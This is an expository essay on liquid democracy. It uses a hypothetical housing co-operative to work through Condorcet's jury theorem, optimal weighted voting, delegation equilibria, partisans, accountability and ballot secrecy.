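In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), Estlund argues that an arrangement has authority over people who were never asked to consent if it would be wrong for them to refuse. He thinks this is true of a decent jury system and, for similar reasons, of democracy. If he is right, Eli is bound, whatever he thinks of Ana, because the voting rule is reasonably accurate and acceptable. Liquid democracy seems likely to pass the test of acceptability that Mill's extra votes fail. But on Estlund's theory, it would also have to be more accurate than universal voting to be the better choice,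 and being acceptable doesn't show that it is.

The escape also depends on delegation being voluntary in practice. Roumeas and Mikhaylovskaya, in *Liquid Democracy and the Problem of Authority*, warn that strategic delegation, the accumulation of votes, and pressure within hierarchies can all undermine the procedure's legitimacy. If a manager suggests that her staff delegate to her, they may not dare to revoke their delegations, even though they can do so at any time. Cai's case is milder because he agreed to let Ben pass his vote on, although he never chose Ana.

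### Delegating to someone with the same values

Many political disputes concern values, and the argument from knowledge is of little use in them. Green-Armytage's advice to delegate to someone with the same values still applies, and he supports it with a model. In his model, each voter has a true position on an issue, which is the policy they would choose if fully informed. An uninformed voter who votes directly misses that position by some error.

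Suppose the co-operative is deciding each member's monthly payment into a repair fund. The table gives hypothetical figures for five members. Each member is equally likely to estimate too high or too low by the amount shown.

| Member | Would choose if fully informed | Error when voting directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | £60 | none |
| Ben | £50 | £12 |
| Cai | £40 | £18 |
| Dee | £55 | £20 |
| Gus | £20 | none |

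Green-Armytage measures a voter's loss, or how badly a vote represents her, by the squared distance between the vote and her true position. If Dee votes directly, her expected loss is 20² = 400. If she delegates to someone whose true position is *d* away from hers and who errs by *e*, her expected loss is *d*² + *e*². For Ana that is 5² + 0 = 25, so Dee should delegate to her rather than vote directly. For Gus it is 35² + 0 = 1,225, so Dee should vote directly rather than delegate to him, even though he knows the accounts as well as Ana does.

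Being able to delegate can't make Dee worse off by her own estimate, since she can still vote directly. Green-Armytage argues that transitive delegation also helps on average, because a delegate will pass votes on only if doing so represents the delegate better. But it can leave some voters worse off, as it does Cai. He delegated to Ben expecting a loss of 10² + 12² = 244, compared with 324 if he voted himself. Ben then delegates to Ana because that cuts his own loss from 144 to 100. Cai's vote now goes to Ana too, who is £20 away from what he wants, so his loss is 400. Both delegations moved his vote towards higher payments, and the differences added up. The argument works on average if such differences are as likely to cancel out as to add up, but if people delegate to somebody slightly more committed than themselves, their votes would tend to drift in one direction.

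This model also gives the group a target when its members have different values. Green-Armytage assumes that the median vote wins, and the target is the median that fully informed voters would have chosen. In a large electorate whose errors are independent and average out to zero, direct voting already comes close to that target. Delegation can help more when many people err in the same direction, perhaps because one side had more money for advertising, but the advertisers could mislead voters about the delegates instead. A decision that hits the target can also be unjust, because a fully informed majority can still treat a minority badly, so Green-Armytage would keep courts that can overrule the voters.

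### Can voters recognise who knows more?

A voter who doesn't understand a policy may not know who does. Blum and Zuber draw on research into voters' competence to argue that ordinary citizens could do what liquid democracy requires of them. Green-Armytage lists some of the evidence a voter can use to judge a possible delegate without understanding the policy: how she has voted before, what she has written, how she performs in debates, and whether politically like-minded friends recommend her.

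Voters do badly in quizzes about politics. Estlund remarks that parents also do badly when pollsters question them about raising healthy, educated children, and many may still make good decisions. But the comparison only shows that quizzes can mislead. Parents see their own child every day, while a voter may never find out whether a delegate was right. In *Political Representation in Liquid Democracy*, Valsangiacomo mentions reputations and stereotypes among the shortcuts that voters use, and a confident speaker can have an undeserved reputation. Voters may also delegate to a partisan without knowing it.

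Green-Armytage suggests a partial remedy he calls a "virtual committee". The voter names several delegates, and the computer casts her vote for whatever a majority of them supports, or for their median when the vote is on an amount. Suppose her true position is in the middle of a scale from 0 to 1 and, as far as she can tell, each delegate could be anywhere on it. The expected squared distance between her position and her vote is 1/12 with one delegate, 1/20 with three and 1/36 with seven. The committee protects her against one bad choice, but it would not help much if she chose all seven because they appeared on the same television programme.

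### Whom do delegates answer to?

A member of parliament who supports an unpopular law has to face the voters on a known date, but Ana doesn't have to answer to anyone in particular. She may not know that one of her four votes came from Cai, and she can stop voting whenever she likes. Eli, Fay and Gus, who lost because of her, can't take votes back from her because they didn't give her any.

Ben and Dee can take their votes back long before the next election, but only if they notice what she did. Valsangiacomo would therefore make every delegate's decisions public and let voters follow their vote along the whole chain. Following a long chain takes so much work that Valsangiacomo expects sensible voters to put their effort into choosing a delegate at the start. Voters should do that, but many of them will then probably miss a bad vote cast three steps down the chain.

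Voters who notice that their delegate has reached a conclusion they don't yet share may drop her too quickly. Valsangiacomo, following the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, thinks a delegate who departs from her voters' wishes owes them an explanation, and that recall should be a last resort. No rule can make voters wait for the explanation, so whether they do depends on the group's habits.

*Choosing Representatives by Proxy Voting*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, instead considers making delegates fiduciaries, legally obliged to vote in the voter's best interests, much as a trustee must look after somebody else's money. A court could probably deal with a delegate who took a bribe, but it would find it much harder to decide whether Ana's vote on the boiler was in Dee's interest. Neither explanations nor fiduciary duties help Eli, who, like anyone else in a minority, can only argue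 and vote.

### Public votes or secret ones?

If votes are public, Dee can check how Ana voted, but Dee's landlord can also check what Dee did with her vote and press her to delegate to him. If votes are secret, the landlord can't check, but Ana can promise to vote one way and then vote another.

One compromise is to treat delegates differently from everyone else. *Melting democracy*, a forum post, proposes that votes and delegations be private for most people and public for anyone who holds more than a certain number of votes. Green-Armytage proposes that "public voters" post their choices in advance, with their reasons if they wish. Other citizens could read these and then secretly copy one of the ballots at a polling station, for a single issue or for all of them.

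This solves most of the problem for ordinary voters, but it has drawbacks. Anonymous ballots rule out Green-Armytage's plan to store votes and let people change them at any time after a decision. In a group of seven, secrecy may fail anyway, because the others could see a published total of four votes for Ana and guess where they came from. Public voters can also still be bribed or threatened, as can members of parliament, who usually vote in public. Green-Armytage would deal with the danger in the same way for both, by outlawing and prosecuting such deals.

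### Separate decisions that do not fit together

Blum and Zuber also object that the basic model can produce inconsistent policy. Suppose the co-operative votes separately on whether to buy a new boiler, keep monthly fees as they are, and leave the savings untouched. It can afford any two of these but not all three. Two members want to pay for the boiler from savings, two want to pay for it by raising fees, and three would rather not buy it. The boiler gets 4 votes out of 7, unchanged fees get 5, and untouched savings get 5. All three proposals pass, although every member had an affordable plan.

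This can happen under universal voting too, but liquid democracy adds another way, because the votes cast on one person's behalf can contradict each other. If Dee delegates to Ana on heating and to Fay on money, Ana may vote to buy the boiler while Fay votes against both ways of paying for it. Each delegate may have made a sensible choice in her own area, but Dee has still supported an impossible plan. The contradiction arises because Dee can choose different specialists for different issues, a freedom the argument from knowledge relies on.

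Blum and Zuber would have an executive check whether proposals are feasible and broker package deals between policy areas. Green-Armytage suggests that voters choose each year between complete budgets from different parties or politicians, then adjust individual taxes and spending items. Either method would stop the co-operative from buying a boiler it has no money for. But a complete budget covers every subject, so Dee would again need one delegate for both heating and money, or have to work out the combination herself. Whoever draws up the packages also decides which combinations the members can vote for. Green-Armytage would choose the options by proportional voting, so that a majority could not keep every other group's plan off the ballot.

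## How many votes should a better-informed voter carry?

Each time a voter delegates to Ana, the group loses an independent judgement. Mooers and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and variety of information. Dee is right six times in ten, so whether the group gains when she delegates depends on how much a judgement of that quality adds to a majority vote. If her judgement were no better than a coin toss, the group would lose nothing.

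### What ordinary judgements add

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic answer in 1785. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) sets out his jury theorem, which assumes that a group chooses by simple majority between two options, exactly one of which is correct, and that both are equally likely beforehand to be correct. It also assumes that all voters have the same competence, meaning the same probability of choosing correctly, and that their choices are independent. If competence is above one half, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If competence is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

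The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares such voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. More tosses make it more likely that most of them come up correct.

If three voters each have a 0.6 probability of being right and vote independently, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, since any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, which is higher than each voter's 0.6. The probability rises to 0.683 with five voters and 0.710 with seven. With 25, it is 0.846, according to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet’s Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022).

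A majority of seven voters who are each right with probability 0.6 is right slightly more often than one expert who is right with probability 0.7, so the group would do worse by letting the expert decide alone than by ignoring her. But it takes many extra voters to make up for lower competence. Three voters at 0.7 reach the right decision with probability 0.784, and it takes fifteen at 0.6 to beat that.

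A group can be more accurate if it gives its best judges more say than if it counts everyone equally or relies on one of the best alone. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider five people with competences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. One of the two best, deciding alone, is right with probability 0.900. Giving all five an equal vote under simple majority lowers this to 0.877. Using the three weaker judges only as tie-breakers, so that the two best decide when they agree and a majority of the other three decides when they don't, raises it to 0.927.

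### The best weights

That rule is a weighted majority vote, with weights given by a formula. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, asked which rule is best for people who share a goal but differ in their ability to judge how to reach it. Lloyd Shapley had proved the same result in 1979, prompted by Grofman's five-person example. He and Grofman later learned that researchers in pattern recognition and automata theory had found it even earlier, in work that was not about voting.

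The group should choose the option that makes the votes cast more likely. Suppose an expert who is right with probability 0.7 votes for A, and two others who are each right with probability 0.6 vote for B. If A is correct, the expert was right and the others were wrong, which has probability 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.112. If B is correct, the expert was wrong and the others were right, which has probability 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.108. The votes are slightly more likely if A is correct, so the group should choose A. If a third person with probability 0.6 of being right also votes for B, the probabilities become 0.0448 if A is correct and 0.0648 if B is correct, so the group should choose B.

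In general, let *q* be a voter's competence. A vote for A has probability *q* if A is correct and 1 − *q* if B is correct, so it multiplies the odds in favour of A by *q*/(1 − *q*). A vote for B divides the odds by the same kind of factor. If the two options start out equally likely, A is more likely to be correct when the factors of its supporters, multiplied together, exceed those of B's supporters. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The group should then choose A if the sum of

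log(*q*/(1 − *q*))

over A's supporters is greater than the sum over B's supporters. This is a weighted majority vote in which log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) is each voter's weight.

Only the ratios between weights matter, so the logarithm can use any base, and an expert's weight can be counted in ordinary votes. An expert who is right 70% of the time, among people who are right 60% of the time, should have log(0.7/0.3) ÷ log(0.6/0.4) = 0.847 ÷ 0.405, or about 2.09 votes. Someone who is right half the time should have no weight, and someone who is never wrong should outweigh everybody else together. If all voters are equally competent, the formula gives them equal weights. This is why simple majority is the best rule in Condorcet's own case, as *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) shows.

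The expert's judgement is worth 2.09 ordinary ones, even though it took seven ordinary voters to outperform her, because the weight compares her with people who agree with one another. When two voters who are each right with probability 0.6 agree, the odds that they are right are 2.25 to 1, nearly as good as her 2.33 to 1. But such voters often disagree, and then their votes cancel out.

A voter's ideal weight depends only on that voter's own competence, but how much influence it gives depends on the other voters. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, a group of three has competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. The best member's weight exceeds the other two members' combined weight, so she should decide alone. If the weakest member improves from 0.55 to 0.65, the other two together outweigh the best member, and giving each member one vote becomes the best rule.

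### What the formula assumes

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if voters' errors are independent given which option is correct. A secret ballot doesn't guarantee this. People who never influence each other may still share evidence, such as the salesman's brochure, or a way of thinking, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Two matching votes from such people should count for less than twice as much as one, and shared errors can matter a great deal in a large electorate.

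When votes are dependent, the best rule may also not be a weighted vote at all. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. The other two are each right with a fairly high probability. If all three agree, they must all be wrong. The best rule would therefore follow a two-to-one majority but do the opposite of a unanimous vote, and no set of weights can produce that. The example is artificial, though they suggest that someone might have bribed or deceived one voter.

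The formula also assumes that, before anyone votes, both options are equally likely to be correct. If boilers of this age rarely fail in winter, the voters' weights would stay the same, but replacing one should require more than a bare weighted majority.

### One expert and four others

Delegation can't normally reproduce the ideal weights, because votes come in whole numbers and every vote the expert gains costs the group somebody else's judgement. A committee of five, with one expert at 0.7 and four others at 0.6, shows how much this matters. The number of ordinary members who are right has these probabilities:

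| Ordinary members who are right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0256 | 0.1536 | 0.3456 | 0.3456 | 0.1296 |

Under universal voting, the committee is right if at least three members vote correctly. If the expert is right, at least two of the others must also be right, which has probability 0.8208. If she is wrong, at least three of the others must be right, which has probability 0.4752. The committee is therefore right with probability 0.7 × 0.8208 + 0.3 × 0.4752 = 0.717.

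If one member now delegates to the expert, the expert has two votes and the three other ordinary members have one each. If the expert is right, the majority needs only one more correct vote, and at least one of the three is right with probability 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. If the expert is wrong, all three must be right, which has probability 0.6³ = 0.216. The group therefore decides correctly with probability 0.7 × 0.936 + 0.3 × 0.216 = 0.720, a small improvement.

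If two members delegate, the expert has three of the five votes and decides alone. The committee is then right with probability 0.700, which is worse than if nobody had delegated.

With ideal weights, all five judgements would count, the expert's for 2.09 and the others' for 1 each. The expert would lose only if all four others opposed her, because one ally would give her side 3.09 votes to 3. The committee would be right with probability 0.7 × 0.9744 + 0.3 × 0.1296 = 0.721. One delegation comes within a thousandth of this, which is the highest probability possible under any rule with these five judgements.

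One delegation helps and two do harm because each changes the outcome only in particular cases. The first matters only if the delegator and two others oppose the expert and the one remaining member. That member's vote cancels one of the opposing three, leaving the expert against two ordinary judgements. Her judgement is worth 2.09 ordinary ones, so the group should follow her, but the margin is narrow and the gain is only 0.003. The second delegation matters only if all three ordinary members who still have a vote after the first delegation oppose her. Their three judgements outweigh hers, so the second delegation produces a loss of 0.020, about seven times the gain from the first. People deciding separately whether to delegate might not stop at one.

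### If the expert knows more

The judgement of an expert who is right with probability 0.8 is worth 3.42 judgements from voters who are right with probability 0.6, and that of an expert who is right with probability 0.9 is worth 5.42. The table gives the probability that a committee of five or eleven is right when it has one expert and every other member is right with probability 0.6.

| Delegations to the expert | Five members, expert at 0.7 | Five, at 0.8 | Five, at 0.9 | Eleven members, expert at 0.7 | Eleven, at 0.8 | Eleven, at 0.9 |
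|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.717 | 0.752 | 0.786 | 0.774 | 0.794 | 0.814 |
| 1 | 0.720 | 0.792 | 0.864 | 0.775 | 0.817 | 0.859 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.760 | 0.823 | 0.887 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.734 | 0.817 | 0.899 |
| 4 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.711 | 0.806 | 0.901 |
| 5 | – | – | – | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.900 |

In the committee of eleven, the best number of delegations is one, two or four, depending on the expert. Dhillon and colleagues prove a general rule for groups of odd size in which one member is an expert and the rest share the same lower competence. The best number of delegations is the expert's worth in ordinary judgements, rounded down, minus one for the vote she already has. If fewer delegations would give her a majority, the group needs only that many. An expert at 0.9 should have five votes by this calculation, but in a committee of five, three votes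 are enough for her to decide every outcome.

The size of the group otherwise makes no difference to the best number. Suppose the expert already holds *k* delegated votes and Dee is considering adding hers. Her choice changes the outcome only if the expert is on the other side and Dee's side is ahead by exactly one vote. Ordinary voters on the expert's side cancel out the same number on Dee's, leaving the expert's *k* + 1 votes against *k* + 2 ordinary judgements, including Dee's. Dee should therefore delegate only if the expert's judgement is worth more than *k* + 2 ordinary ones. In a larger group, more voters cancel out, but the comparison stays the same. The benefit is smaller in a larger group, though, since one delegation to an expert at 0.7 adds 0.003 in a committee of five and less than 0.002 in a committee of eleven.

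How many votes an expert should carry depends on how much more competent she is than the other members. If the ordinary members' competence rose from 0.6 to 0.65, an expert at 0.8 would be worth 2.24 of them instead of 3.42, and should receive one delegation instead of two.

In the housing co-operative, Ana votes correctly with probability 0.8 and each of the other six members with probability 0.6, so Ana should have three votes, including her own. Three members delegated to her, which gave her four. The co-operative would decide correctly with probability 0.766 if all seven members voted directly, 0.805 with two delegations to Ana, and 0.800 with three. Cai therefore improved the group's chances by taking his vote back, even if he learned nothing from the engineer's report.

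Ana and Ben favoured replacing the boiler, and the other five members opposed it. Ben's judgement offsets one of theirs, leaving Ana's, which is worth 3.42 ordinary judgements, against four. "No" was therefore more likely to be right, with probability 0.56, but "yes" won until Cai took his vote back.

### Who should delegate, and to whom

So far all the ordinary members have been equally competent, so it made no difference which of them delegated. When they differ, the least competent should delegate first, because the group then loses the least information. Dhillon and colleagues give the example of four informed voters who are right with probability 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6. Under the ideal weights, the best of them wins with any one ally and loses only to the other three together. Now add a fifth member who knows nothing about the question. If she votes at random, the group is right with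 probability 0.770. If she delegates to the best voter, the group loses no information, and that voter has two votes while the others have one each. This produces the same outcome as the ideal weights and raises the probability to 0.821. Dhillon and colleagues prove that, with enough such members, delegation can always do as well as the ideal weights.

The distribution of delegations also matters. Shapley and Grofman's group has two experts, each with a 0.9 probability of being right, and three other members at 0.6. When everyone votes directly, the majority is right with probability 0.877. If one ordinary member delegates to either expert, this rises to 0.918. It stays there if a second member delegates to the other expert. If the second member chooses the same expert, she holds three of the five votes and decides alone, so the probability falls to 0.900.

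### How well must the group know who is competent?

A small difference in competence can determine whether delegation helps or harms. With an expert at 0.7, even one delegation does harm once the others' competence exceeds 0.604, because two of their votes together should then count for more than the expert's. Mooers and colleagues give the general condition for a group of odd size with one expert. If twice the weight of the least competent member is greater than the expert's weight, delegation cannot improve on universal voting. Members of a real committee don't know whether their colleagues are right 60% or 61% of the time. A mistake this close to the threshold does little harm, because the possible gain from delegating is also tiny.

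A larger gap in accuracy between the expert and the other voters leaves more room for error in choosing the number of delegations. If the others have an accuracy of 0.6, two delegations are best for any expert between about 0.77 and 0.83. In the committee of eleven, one or three delegations would still be much better than none for an expert at 0.8.

Groups could try to estimate competence from past decisions. As *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) points out, Nitzan and Paroush's result doesn't cover estimated competences, and often nobody learns which past decisions were correct. Grofman and colleagues get round the second problem with a method they compare to marking a true-or-false exam without an answer key. The more often someone agrees with the majority, the more competent they probably are. This works if the majority is usually right and people judge independently. But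 if most members share a mistaken belief, the method will rate them highly and give the least weight to whoever sees the mistake.

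## Would rational voters delegate the right amount?

The previous section showed how many delegations would be best if one person could assign them all. In practice, each member decides alone, often without knowing what the others will do. Game theorists therefore look for equilibria, in which no voter would gain by changing only their own choice. For the housing co-operative, delegating the right amount and delegating too much are both equilibria.

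Suppose all seven members want the correct outcome, and everyone but Ana either votes directly or delegates to her. As before, Ana is right with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.6.

| Members delegating to Ana | Probability that the group is right | Could one member raise it by changing their own choice? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.766 | Yes, by delegating |
| 1 | 0.798 | Yes, by delegating |
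| 2 | 0.805 | No |
| 3 | 0.800 | Yes, by voting |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 0.800 | No |

With four delegators, Ana holds five of the seven votes. If Cai takes his vote back, she still has a majority and the group's chances stay the same, so he has no reason to do so. Two people would have to take their votes back together to raise the group's chances to 0.805. This equilibrium is fragile, though, because Cai would lose nothing by voting, and if he did, one of the three remaining delegators would gain by voting too.

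### Why the best joint plan is an equilibrium

In the model of Dhillon and colleagues, a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. Some members are partisans, and the rest, called truth-seekers, want the correct outcome. Each truth-seeker privately forms a judgement, and then all members vote, abstain or delegate at the same time. Delegation is transitive, votes caught in a cycle count as abstentions, and a coin toss breaks ties. In one version, everyone knows the others' competence and who the partisans are. In another, members know only their own competence and whether they are partisans themselves.

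Rational partisans vote for their own option, since doing so never hurts them and sometimes helps. The truth-seekers then have identical interests, because each gains if the group is right and loses if it is wrong. When their combined choices give the group its best chance of being right, no truth-seeker can do better by switching, since any switch that helped one of them would also raise the group's chance. That combination is therefore an equilibrium. Andrew McLennan published this argument about voters with a shared goal in 1998.

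The best equilibrium of liquid democracy is therefore at least as good as the best one under voting with abstention, because members can still vote or abstain as before, and having more options can't lower the best result the group could reach. It is also at least as good as the best one under representative democracy, which in this model restricts delegation to a fixed list of representatives.

The argument doesn't guarantee that delegation improves anything. If the expert is so good that she should decide alone, the others can achieve that by abstaining. Dhillon and colleagues find that in a group of odd size *N* with one expert and no partisans, delegation strictly beats abstention when the expert is worth more than 2 ordinary members but no more than (*N* + 1)/2. In the seven-member co-operative, the upper limit is 4 and Ana is worth 3.42, so delegation strictly beats abstention there.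 Mooers and colleagues report a more general condition from a 2025 version of the model, in which enough variation in competence guarantees a strict improvement over abstention alone.

The previous section's rule for the best number of delegations covers only what Dhillon and colleagues call neutral plans, in which a member's decision to vote, abstain or delegate doesn't depend on which option they favour. Plans that aren't neutral can do slightly better. For example, suppose one of five members is right with probability 0.8 and the other four are each right with probability 0.6. The best neutral plan lets the expert decide alone, so the group is right with probability 0.800. Following the expert is the wrong choice only when all four others disagree with her.

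Now suppose two of the four vote if they favour "yes" and delegate to each other if they favour "no". The other two vote if they favour "no" and delegate to the expert if they favour "yes". When the expert favours "yes" and everyone else favours "no", the first pair's delegations form a cycle, so their votes are not counted, and the second pair outvotes her 2 to 1. In every other case her side wins. The plan corrects one of the two possible mistakes and raises the group's chance of being right to 0.803. A real committee seems unlikely to arrive at this plan, which is a reason for caution about claims that concern only the best equilibrium.

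### What uninformed members can contribute

Members who know nothing about a question can cancel out partisans, as well as delegating to experts at no cost in information.

In the previous section, four experts needed only one uninformed member in their group to match the ideal weights and be right with probability 0.821. Dhillon and colleagues say that the group needs at least three uninformed members, but weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1, which require only one, are sufficient.

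Suppose two partisans join the group and vote "yes" whatever the facts. If the uninformed members abstain and the experts cast one vote each, the group's chance of being right is 0.688, because "yes" starts two votes ahead. With three uninformed members, two can vote "no" to cancel the partisans and the third can delegate to the best expert, which brings the chance back to 0.821. Dhillon and colleagues prove that this strategy always works with enough uninformed members, even if those members are very slightly better than a coin toss.

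The two members who vote "no" have no opinion about the boiler. They have to know how many partisans there are and which side they are on, and agree on who will cancel the partisans' votes. If all three vote "no", they cancel those votes but also bias the result toward "no".

### Nine members who delegate too much

Dhillon and colleagues also describe an equilibrium with too much delegation that is harder to escape than the one in the co-operative. The group has one expert, who is right with probability 0.7, and eight other members, who are each right with probability 0.6. The expert's vote should count 2.09 times as much as an ordinary member's, so exactly one person should delegate to her, giving her two votes.

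In the bad equilibrium, two members delegate to the expert. The other six form three pairs, and one member of each pair delegates to the other. Four people cast votes, the expert with weight 3 and the rest with weight 2 each.

| Who delegates | Weights of the casting voters | Probability that the group is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nine votes of 1 | 0.757 |
| One member, to the expert | Expert 2, seven others 1 each | 0.759 |
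| Two to the expert, three to other members | Expert 3, three others 2 each | 0.720 |

The group in the last row would do better if nobody delegated, because delegation discards five of its nine judgements. It does combine the remaining four as the ideal weights would, so the expert's side wins unless all three others oppose her.

Suppose one of the expert's two delegators votes in person. The expert then has 2 votes, the same as each of the three other large voters, and the former delegator has 1. Any three of these five people have a majority, so the group behaves like a committee of five with one vote each, and its chance of being right falls to 0.717. The former delegator adds a judgement, but the expert loses the advantage she needs over the other large voters.

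A delegator in one of the pairs does no better by voting in person, which reduces his partner's weight from 2 to 1. The outcome changes only when the expert and the partner agree, and the delegator and the two other large voters disagree with them. The expert's side would have won 5 to 4 but now loses 5 to 4. That side had slightly better evidence, since the expert and the partner together are worth 3.09 ordinary judgements against 3, so the group's chance of deciding correctly falls to 0.719.

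Redirecting a delegation doesn't help either, nor does any change a casting voter could make alone. But if one of the expert's delegators and one of the paired delegators both voted in person, the probability would rise to 0.723. Every member has made a reasonable choice given what the others are doing, yet the group is worse off than under universal voting.

Some equilibria are even worse. If Ana and everyone else in the co-operative delegated to Gus, he would decide alone and be right six times in ten. No one could change the result by taking their vote back, because Gus would still hold six of the seven votes. The same could happen in a group of a thousand, however much its members knew between them. Other voting rules have bad equilibria too. If everyone votes "yes" regardless of their own judgement, no single voter can change the result. Dhillon and colleagues conclude that delegation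 makes this existing problem worse by adding more bad equilibria.

### Who should be the one to delegate?

In the nine-member group, exactly one of eight equally competent people should delegate, and nothing about the problem determines which one. Suppose they can't discuss it and each delegates with probability 1/8, so that one does on average. Sometimes nobody delegates, and often two or more do. The group is then right with probability 0.751, which is worse than the 0.757 it would get if delegation were impossible. Having exactly one person delegate would improve on 0.757 by only 0.002, and the members lose more than that by failing to coordinate.

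Differences in competence make coordination easier, even when members know only their own competence. Dhillon and colleagues take an example from Campbell and colleagues of a three-member group. One member is known to be an expert who is right with probability 0.7. Each of the other two is right with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, with every value equally likely.

Suppose Dee is one of the two ordinary members. Her choice changes the result only if the other one votes and both of them disagree with the expert. In that case, voting makes the expert lose and delegating makes her win. Let *c* be the competence at which Dee is indifferent and *m* the average competence of an ordinary member who votes. Then

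0.7 × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *m*) = 0.3 × *c* × *m*.

The left side is the probability that the expert is right and the two others are wrong, and the right side is the probability that the expert is wrong and the two others are right. The solution is *c* = 0.572, so members below that level delegate and members above it vote. About a third of ordinary members should delegate, and each can decide without consulting the others. The group is then right with probability 0.712, compared with 0.696 under universal voting and 0.700 if the expert always decides. Mooers and colleagues prove that in their wider version of this model, for any group size, there is always an equilibrium with delegation that beats universal voting.

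Overdelegation can survive here as well. In the five-member version that Mooers and colleagues study, everyone delegating to the only expert is an equilibrium, even though the group would be more likely to succeed if everyone voted. With three experts among fifteen members, universal delegation to the experts is no longer an equilibrium. If all the other ordinary members delegate, Dee's vote can matter only when the experts disagree, which makes delegating to one of them less attractive. Having several recognised experts may therefore reduce the risk of overdelegation.

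### When delegating is the obvious choice

Voters can sometimes find the best choice without guessing what other voters will do. One choice dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other voters do, and better in some cases. Game theorists can predict behaviour by removing every dominated choice, then any that have become dominated as a result, and repeating this until no dominated choices remain.

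Dhillon and colleagues apply this to another group of nine. Three members are partisans for "yes" and one for "no". Of the five truth-seekers, one knows the answer for certain and the other four are less well informed.

Without delegation, those four have to divide their roles precisely. If two vote "no" and two abstain, they cancel the partisans and the fully informed member breaks the tie. But if all four abstain, "yes" wins 3 to 2 even when "no" is correct, and if all four vote "no", then "no" wins 5 to 4 even when "yes" is correct. Each possible vote is the best response to something the other three might do, so repeatedly removing dominated choices doesn't determine how the four will vote.

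With delegation, it takes two rounds. The first leaves the partisans voting for their own side and the fully informed member voting for the correct outcome. After that, delegating to the informed member can't hurt any of the other four and sometimes helps, so none of them needs to know what the other three have chosen. If all four delegate, the informed member has five of the nine votes and the group is always right. Under representative democracy, voters can do the same only if the informed member is on the list of representatives.

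A truth-seeker doesn't have to be certain, as long as her judgement is worth more than those of all the other truth-seekers combined and partisans aren't too numerous. For Ana to outweigh six members who are each right with probability 0.6, her competence would have to exceed 0.919. At 0.92, delegation would raise the co-operative's chance of being right from 0.799 to 0.920, a much larger gain than any in the earlier examples. With eight ordinary members instead of six, the threshold is 0.962, and it keeps rising as the group grows.

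In these groups one person should decide alone, so the others cannot delegate too much to her. The argument doesn't apply to the harder cases, where members have to stop at one or two delegations. It also requires everyone to know who the exceptional expert is.

Members could instead share information by telling each other what they think before voting. Dhillon and colleagues expect this to be less reliable when the group includes partisans, who would say whatever helped their side. Even without partisans, everyone might disbelieve what the others say, which leaves nobody a reason to say anything informative. Votes delegated to Ana count even if nobody has listened to her explanation, though members still need some reason to choose her.

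### Delegating to a partisan by mistake

Members of a real group may not know who the partisans are. Gus could present himself as a heating expert while privately planning to oppose any spending.

A delegate who might be a partisan is like a less competent expert. Suppose a delegate is right with probability 0.8 if they seek the truth, but has probability *t* of being a partisan, who is equally likely to favour either option and so is right half the time. The delegate's vote is then correct with probability 0.8 × (1 − *t*) + 0.5 × *t*. If everyone else is right with probability 0.6, the first delegation to this person helps only if *t* is below about 36%, and a second helps only if *t* is below about 10%. Moderate suspicion is therefore enough to reduce the right number of delegations from two to one.

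Dhillon and colleagues prove that the best equilibrium of liquid democracy is still at least as good as the best equilibrium under either of the other two systems. Their proof replaces the partisans with imaginary members who share the truth-seekers' goal but can vote for only one option. These members behave exactly as sensible partisans do, and everyone in the imaginary group has the same goal, so the earlier argument applies.

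The theorem doesn't rule out that the best plan involves no delegation. In one example, however, delegation helps even though nobody can identify the partisans. The group has three members, one of whom is certainly a partisan, but for an unknown side. Each of the other two has a 40% chance of knowing the answer, a 40% chance of knowing nothing and a 20% chance of being a partisan, split evenly between the two sides.

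If the second member knows nothing, she should delegate to the third, and if he knows nothing, he should delegate to her. When she delegates and the third member is informed, he has two votes and the group is certain to be right. When he is a partisan or also knows nothing, the group has an even chance of being right whatever she does. Delegation raises the group's probability of being right from 0.70 to 0.78. When one member is informed, another is a partisan on the wrong side, and the remaining one knows nothing, no rule that gives everyone the same voting power and forbids transfers could guarantee the correct outcome.

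That example depends on partisans being equally common on both sides, so that a vote delegated to one of them by mistake adds no bias. Delegation could do more harm if most of the hidden partisans wanted the same thing. In *Risky Vote Delegation*, Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Schneider study a related danger on blockchains, where users vote to validate transactions or govern the system. Voting is costly, so well-behaved users may abstain or delegate, while misbehaving users always vote. If there are many misbehaving users, both delegation and conventional voting fail.

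Other rules can also handle private information better than delegation does. Suppose Eli and Fay are each right with probability 0.6, and Ana is either no better than they are or completely certain, but only she knows which. If members may cast part of a vote, everyone who is unsure can cast 0.4 of a vote, and Ana can cast a full vote when she is certain. She can then outvote the other two when she is certain, but not otherwise. Eli and Fay can't achieve this by delegating, because they have to decide whether to delegate without knowing whether Ana is certain. Dhillon and colleagues suggest combining delegation with partial votes.

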